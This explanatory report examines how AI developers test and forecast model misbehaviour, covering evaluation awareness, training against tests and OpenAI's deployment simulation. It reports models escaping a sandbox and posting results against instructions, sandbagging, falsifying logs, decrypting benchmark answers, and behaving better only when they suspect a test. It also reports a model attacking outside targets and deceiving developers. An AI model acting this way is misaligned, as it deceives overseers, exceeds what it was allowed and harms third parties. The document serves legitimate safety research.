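The study by Chen and colleagues is large by the standards of the field, but its 17 models come from only five developers, with seven from the Qwen family and five from OpenAI. Of the five models they held out, only DeepSeek-V3.1 is unrelated to any of the 12 used for fitting. Those 12 include two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, for example. The test is therefore only partly out of sample, like a test of CMIP5 constraints on CMIP6 models that reuse CMIP5 code. The held-out models are also the "strongest" only within this set. The weakest of them barely outranks the best of the other 12, and all five are weaker than the language models that made the forecasts.

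The formula that Pennell and Reichler applied to climate models shows how much this could matter. If the errors of every pair of these 17 models had a correlation of 0.5, the set would contain as much information as

17 / (1 + 16 × 0.5²) = 3.4

independent models. The 0.5 is only an illustration.

A search for an X among so few models would also turn up many coincidental correlations. The 16 failure modes form 120 pairs. Even if they were all unrelated, about six pairs would correlate significantly at the 5% level.

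AI models can also agree because they share training data. They learn from much the same internet text, and some learn from one another's answers. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained copies of a Llama model on ordinary answers written by three other models, without trying to instil any particular trait. The copy trained on a Qwen model's answers changed in the ways that Qwen had differed from Llama, with a correlation of 0.90. For the copy trained on Nemotron's answers, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. Two models from different companies may therefore behave alike because one has learned from the other, or both from a third.

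The tests can share a source as well. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o drafted both the bad training examples and the multiple-choice questions, so some of the apparent spread of misbehaviour could come from a model responding to a familiar style. Training against safety tests is a further problem because it may change X without changing Y.

A stricter test would hold out all of one developer's models, or count each developer only once, as some climate scientists do with modelling centres. Counting each developer once would leave Chen and colleagues with five models, too few to rule out chance even for a correlation of 0.8.

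## Training AI models against the tests used to judge them

AI developers often train and choose their models using the same tests that later serve as evidence of good behaviour. These tests, usually called alignment tests, put a model in situations where it could deceive, cheat or exceed its instructions, and count how often it does. Using the tests this way is the closest counterpart in AI development to tuning a climate model to the temperature record, although the comparison is an inference from how the two fields work.

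### Training, selection and leakage

A test shapes a model most directly when the developer trains the model on similar cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a close example. During internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted computing environment, then posted its results on a public website against instructions. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this tendency. The company suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that can pause a session.

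OpenAI found that improving a model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, so training guided by tests can work. But OpenAI introduced the monitor alongside the other changes, so it is hard to tell how much the model itself improved. OpenAI also replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. This replay resembles checking a tuned climate model against the record used to tune it. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated safety training can overfit to the tests that exposed the failures, and may teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

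A developer can also let a test influence the result without training on it, by testing many versions and keeping the best. Suppose that 20 versions all misbehave in 5% of conversations, and the developer tests each one on 200. By luck, the best-scoring version will misbehave in only about 2.4% of its test conversations on average. In another 200 conversations, the same version would misbehave in about 5%.

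Selection does less harm when the developer simply rejects whatever fails. In another invented case, 20% of versions are sound, and the test passes 90% of the sound ones and 15% of the rest. The probability that a version is sound if it passes is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%

The probability stays at 60% even if nine versions failed first, provided each attempt is fresh. If the developer instead trains every version until it passes, without making any of them sounder, the probability drops back to 20%. Real development is usually somewhere between these cases, because the failures influence what the developer tries next. As with a climate model tried at every setting, a pass after many attempts is hardly any evidence for the training method, though it is still evidence for that version.

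Test material can leak into training data unintentionally. OpenAI found this with SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and now recommends a different test. A model can also find leaked answers while taking a test. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp's answers have reached the public web through papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

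Both measure capability, where a leak inflates the score by supplying answers. If alignment tests leak, a model might instead learn what an alignment test looks like.

### Two models with the same score

In a climate model, strong aerosol cooling can hide a high sensitivity. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is in a test, could hide a tendency to misbehave in much the same way. If u is how often a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, s is the share of cases in which it does suspect one, and suspicion always makes it hold back, then

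observed rate = u × (1 − s)

Here are two invented models. Suspicion makes no difference to Model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when it suspects no test | 1% | 20% |
| Tests in which it suspects a test | no effect | 95% |
| Real uses in which it suspects a test | no effect | 5% |
| Misbehaviour in tests | 1% | 20% × 0.05 = 1% |
| Misbehaviour in real use | 1% | 20% × 0.95 = 19% |

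Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because it would only confirm both 1% scores more precisely. Training can also produce a false improvement. If training had raised the share of tests that Model B recognises from 50% to 95% and changed nothing else, the model's test score would have fallen from 10% to 1%, but its behaviour in real use would not have changed.

Model B differs from Model A in that it misbehaves in 20% of the tests it fails to recognise as tests, but a developer would have to know which tests those are to see the difference. If Model B mentions its suspicion in only a third of the tests it recognises, its misbehaviour rate in the tests without such a remark is 0.01 / 0.683, or about 1.5%, which is hard to tell apart from Model A's 1%.

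### What happened while OpenAI trained o3

The best-documented case of evaluation awareness growing during training is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Schoen and others reported in 2025 that o3 occasionally remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of the model saved during training to find where these remarks came from.

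One stretch of reinforcement learning was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. None of the training tasks were alignment tests, so a model can apparently learn to recognise these tests without being trained on them.

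Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit, metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Metagaming became more common even in tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its own deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The model's awareness of being tested increased during training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

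More awareness did not generally mean better behaviour. In many of the tests, misbehaviour stayed about as common as before or increased. The later stages of training, which included safety training, then had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log of readings that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
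| Answering badly to avoid a penalty for scoring well | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparently excellent result on the log test could mean that o3 learned to be honest or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. In terms of the invented example, they do not know whether training brought o3 closer to Model A or to Model B.

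In real use, researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures come from models other than o3 and include only reasoning that the models wrote out, but they are consistent with the assumption that a model suspects it is being tested far less often in real use than during a test.

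### Better behaviour in tests, and worse

One experiment comes close to showing a real Model B. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

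The result comes from a couple of days' work and rests on one line added to one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Both figures also come from tests, and Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised the task as a test even without the extra line, so 34% could underestimate how often it would cheat if it didn't suspect a test. On the other hand, few real tasks offer such an obvious chance to cheat.

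A larger comparison found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which the model runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six did worse in tests than in real situations that called for a similar decision.

Hsu and Arnesen think the gap arises from what a model believes the test is for. It was largest in the models that most often named the wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would respect in real use. In an experiment, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

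This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed that the task measured behaviour and not just that it was a test. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because a real situation that seems similar to a test may still be easier. Even the direction in which to correct a test score is uncertain, because Model B's score is too good while the scores of these six models were too bad.

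### How well developers can measure awareness

Developers publish some figures on evaluation awareness in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

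cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The invented example gives a rough idea of what is at stake. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in 43% of tests, and never arose in real use, the real rate would be 1 / 0.57, or about 1.75 times the tested rate. That is far less than Model B's factor of 19. But if awareness arises mostly when the model is tempted to misbehave, the factor could be much larger, and if it makes behaviour worse, the tests would overstate the problem.

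Figures from different reports are hard to compare. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondary source, gives a rate of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. That is how often the model detected a test, whereas the 43% for Mythos 5.2 includes only cases where detection affected a choice. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that awareness has declined.

Reading what models write is a poor substitute for looking inside them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six models with public weights for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished tests from real use, using 16 pairs of prompts in which one mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In every model, at the best layer, this pattern separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each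 model's answers to the honesty test gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The rank correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote was below 0.19 in every model, and for most of the models it was no stronger than with a random pattern.

Real conversations also differ from test questions in style and subject, so the pattern may partly detect those differences. But it is related to awareness, since artificially strengthening it made models mention tests more often. Heidari and colleagues also followed the Olmo 3 models through training. The internal distinction was present before fine-tuning and became clearer in the first round. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% to 3.4% in that round, and was 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

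Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

### A release decided by tests

Developers nevertheless rely on alignment tests for major decisions. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

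Jain's explanation leaves open whether OpenAI had kept these tests separate from development. This matters less when a model fails than when it passes. Scores tend to improve when developers train a model on a test or use the test to choose between versions, and when the model holds back bad behaviour because it suspects a test. A model that still does badly therefore probably has a real problem. The main reason for doubt is Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models can also behave worse in tests than in actual use. If a misleading failure delays a release, that mistake is usually less serious than releasing a model that behaves unacceptably.

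A pass by the next model would be harder to interpret. If OpenAI used Astra's failures to guide further training and then judged the result by the same tests, a higher score could mean that the model was better or that it had been fitted to the tests. Jackson approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. An outside body with its own tests would also help with the fitting problem, because the developer could not have trained on those tests.

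### Where the comparison with climate fails

An AI model's behaviour can depend on whether it seems to be in a test, so testing it can change the behaviour being measured. The climate does not react to measurement, and a thermometer's error does not depend on what scientists hope to find. In climate science, only the models can be tuned to pass a test, not the climate itself.

The second difference favours developers. Training an AI model to do better on a test changes the system whose behaviour they want to predict, and may make it safer, whereas tuning a climate model to the record does not change the Earth, so the improvement may exist only in the model. A philosopher who distrusts data already used for tuning would therefore be too quick to dismiss every improvement on a test used in training. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that some of these improvements carry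 over to real use.

But this also makes predictions harder to check. A forecast that a model will misbehave in 5% of conversations may lead the developer to retrain it, which changes the system the forecast described, so nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. Climate projections have a milder form of this problem. Governments may cut emissions in response to them, but this changes the forcing and not the physics, so scientists can still compare warming per unit of forcing.

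### Held-out tests, advance predictions and disclosure

A held-out test plays no part in training a model or choosing between versions. It corrects for the luck in the best score out of 20 versions, and it guards against leakage if the developer keeps its contents private. It would not expose Model B, which scores 1% on any new test that it recognises as easily as the old ones. A test also stops being held out once developers change the model in response to a failure on it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers also turn misbehaviour caught in real use into tests and then optimise against them. They fear that this could keep favouring models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them.

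Before releasing a model, developers could also publish the rate at which they expect a behaviour to occur in real use, along with the margin of error and the exact version of the model. A developer who predicted 1% for Model B would soon see a measured rate of 19%. Publishing the prediction wouldn't prevent the error, but it would stop the developer from reinterpreting the test afterwards. This works only if someone can detect the behaviour in real use and the developer leaves that version unchanged long enough to measure the rate.

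Chen and colleagues propose forecasting before training, which avoids some of the rounds of failure and repair. But if a developer tries many datasets and keeps the one with the lowest forecast, that forecast will tend to be too low, because choosing it is another form of selection, like picking the best of 20 scores.

Disclosure is probably the easiest remedy. If a developer states which tests influenced training, how many versions it tried and which tests it used to choose between them, outsiders can discount the scores accordingly rather than discard them. Similarly, data used to tune a climate model can still count as evidence when scientists know how flexible the model was. Developers could also report how much a model's behaviour changes when it has reason to suspect it is being tested, as in peralice's experiment but with many more tasks, and whether it changes for better or worse.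 Publishing the test questions is riskier, because they could end up in the next model's training data. Developers could instead show them privately to an outside auditor.

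## Forecasts of AI misbehaviour checked after release

OpenAI has begun to predict how often a new model will misbehave in real use and to compare the predictions with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), call the method deployment simulation. They take conversations that users had with an older model, remove the older model's last reply and have the new model write another. The forecast is the share of new replies that contain misbehaviour.

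### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues randomly pick conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader, another AI model with fixed instructions, counts the known kinds. After release, the same grader counts the known kinds in the new model's replies to users.

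If r(X→Y) is the rate when X answers Y's users, and r(X) is X's real rate after release, the forecast assumes that

r(X→Y) ≈ r(X)

The grader looks for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or vulnerable users, and include hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

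### Blind and retrospective forecasts

Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They studied three earlier releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in retrospect. These studies resemble hindcasts, because when the researchers chose the categories and built the simulation, they already knew a good deal about how those models had behaved. For example, they included calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, because GPT-5.1 had already done it. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are stronger evidence because knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced them. Hausfather and colleagues judged old climate projections only on the years after publication for the same reason.

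The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind, though made after the release. The researchers kept the same categories and statistical tests. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

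### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's older method uses "challenging prompts", real requests that had made previous models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories. Across the three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the real rate in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the older method in seven (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the older method in two.

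The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In the ten cases that did not concern extremism, the simulation was right nine times and the older method seven. Including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16. For GPT-5.4, both were right in seven of nine. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the gap between 92% and 54% makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

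### Assuming that nothing changes

A forecaster could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. This is a hard baseline to beat when successive models are similar. It also costs almost nothing, so a forecasting method has to improve on it to be worth running. Here are some of the rates per 100,000 replies that Williams and colleagues report:

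| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

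OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. It also reports that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change worked about as well as the simulation. The median error, calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories, is a factor of about 1.5 with either method. The simulation missed by more than a factor of two in five categories and the no-change assumption did so in seven, but the worst miss from assuming no change was only about fivefold. The correlation between forecast and actual rates also barely separates the two methods. It is 0.91 on a logarithmic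 scale across the three releases, but for GPT-5.4 alone it is about 0.88 with the simulation and 0.87 with the old rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast gets the rough order right.

The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Tossing a coin would give eight or more wins out of 11 about 11% of the time. Selecting these 11 categories also favours the simulation, because they are by definition the ones where assuming no change failed. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change this much.

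The researchers had registered a test on all 20 categories together, and the simulation did not pass it. The test penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed counts. If p is the forecast rate and θ (theta) the real one, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is roughly

θ ln(θ/p) + p − θ

Common behaviours therefore affect the penalty much more than rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the one for extremism by a factor of 3.5, but the first added about 40 times as much to the penalty. On average, the simulation had a slightly higher penalty than the no-change assumption (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered before release did no better (p = 0.64), and they did not significantly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The final forecasts did beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not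 count this as confirmation because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Yet the no-change assumption can never warn of a change. Lying about tools tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, which is the kind of warning a developer needs. For calculator hacking, the simulation gave false reassurance: it predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled. A developer who saw only these two forecasts could not have told which to trust.

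Some of the changes also rest on very few replies. The extremism rate of 4.6 per 100,000 corresponds to about 32 replies in the sample of roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. The earlier rate of 0.9 comes from only a few replies in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, so the fivefold rise could have looked quite different with another sample.

### Different conversations or an imperfect copy

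A forecast can fail because users talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. The overall error is then a product of two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor comes from the change in conversations and the second from the imperfect copy. The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5 times. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed. The two factors can also cancel each other out, as compensating errors do in a climate model.

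The small first factor suggests that users did not change their behaviour much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But these were similar models released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions.

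The simulation also replaces only one reply, so it doesn't show whether the new model would correct a misleading answer or make things worse if the user asked a follow-up question. Simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, though this could change as models take on longer tasks.

### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations should give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test, since real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using a second copy of the model to classify conversations as real use or as a test, and monitors to read its reasoning:

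| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier seems to have relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The method's clearest success is that it greatly reduces the danger, at least in ordinary chat, of a model behaving well only because it recognises the test.

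Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with the real one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When they also gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

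### Public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in 19 categories with the models' real rates.

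The correlation was 0.65 on the logarithmic scale, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. Such estimates are rough, but outsiders usually don't know the previous model's real rates, so they cannot make a forecast by assuming those rates will stay the same.

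WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although they were older than the behaviour, so old conversations can expose a new fault in a model. They are much less accurate for predicting behaviour that involves tools or longer tasks, with errors in six such categories about 37 times larger than in the rest. This is to be expected, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

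Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment audits, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). But this only compares one test with another, because the other developers' rates of misbehaviour in real use are private. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

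### Later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but checking them has proved difficult. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), released with the model in April, included predicted rates and described the method as "still experimental". In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that OpenAI could not fairly check those predictions because it had since changed the simulation too much. The April card predicted about 56 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5, while the July card predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of that drop probably comes from changes in measurement, because the July simulations showed about the same amount of disallowed content from both models on average. A developer can check a forecast only if it keeps the old measuring procedure, even after finding a better one.

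OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own past conversations and compared the results with its real rates, which were already available. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how faithful the simulation is, but not whether the forecast allows for new conversations.

The closest thing to a later check concerns coding work inside OpenAI. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal use found increases "of similar magnitude", but gives no rates for comparison. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based on the old model's use alone.

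The simulation predicted that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would seriously misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but the card does not compare the predicted improvement with rates from real use.

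The simulation was also easier to recognise than the one for ChatGPT. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. When tasks in which either model showed such awareness were excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this excludes only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and the same card reports that Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in its reasoning than earlier models did.

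### Rare acts and unfamiliar situations

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With N replayed conversations and a behaviour that occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once is about

1 − e^(−Np)

If a type of misbehaviour occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once. Over a billion real conversations, it would occur about 100 times. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for this selection. That would help with rare events in familiar situations, but not with situations absent from the old conversations.

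None of Astra's replayed coding sessions received the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated cybersecurity challenges where previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It sometimes wrote malicious code for open-source projects or invented identities to deceive their developers. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may not do the same in reality. But OpenAI's earlier models had already caused a real security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on very difficult problems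 of this kind. A random sample of ordinary coding tasks would hardly ever include such a problem.
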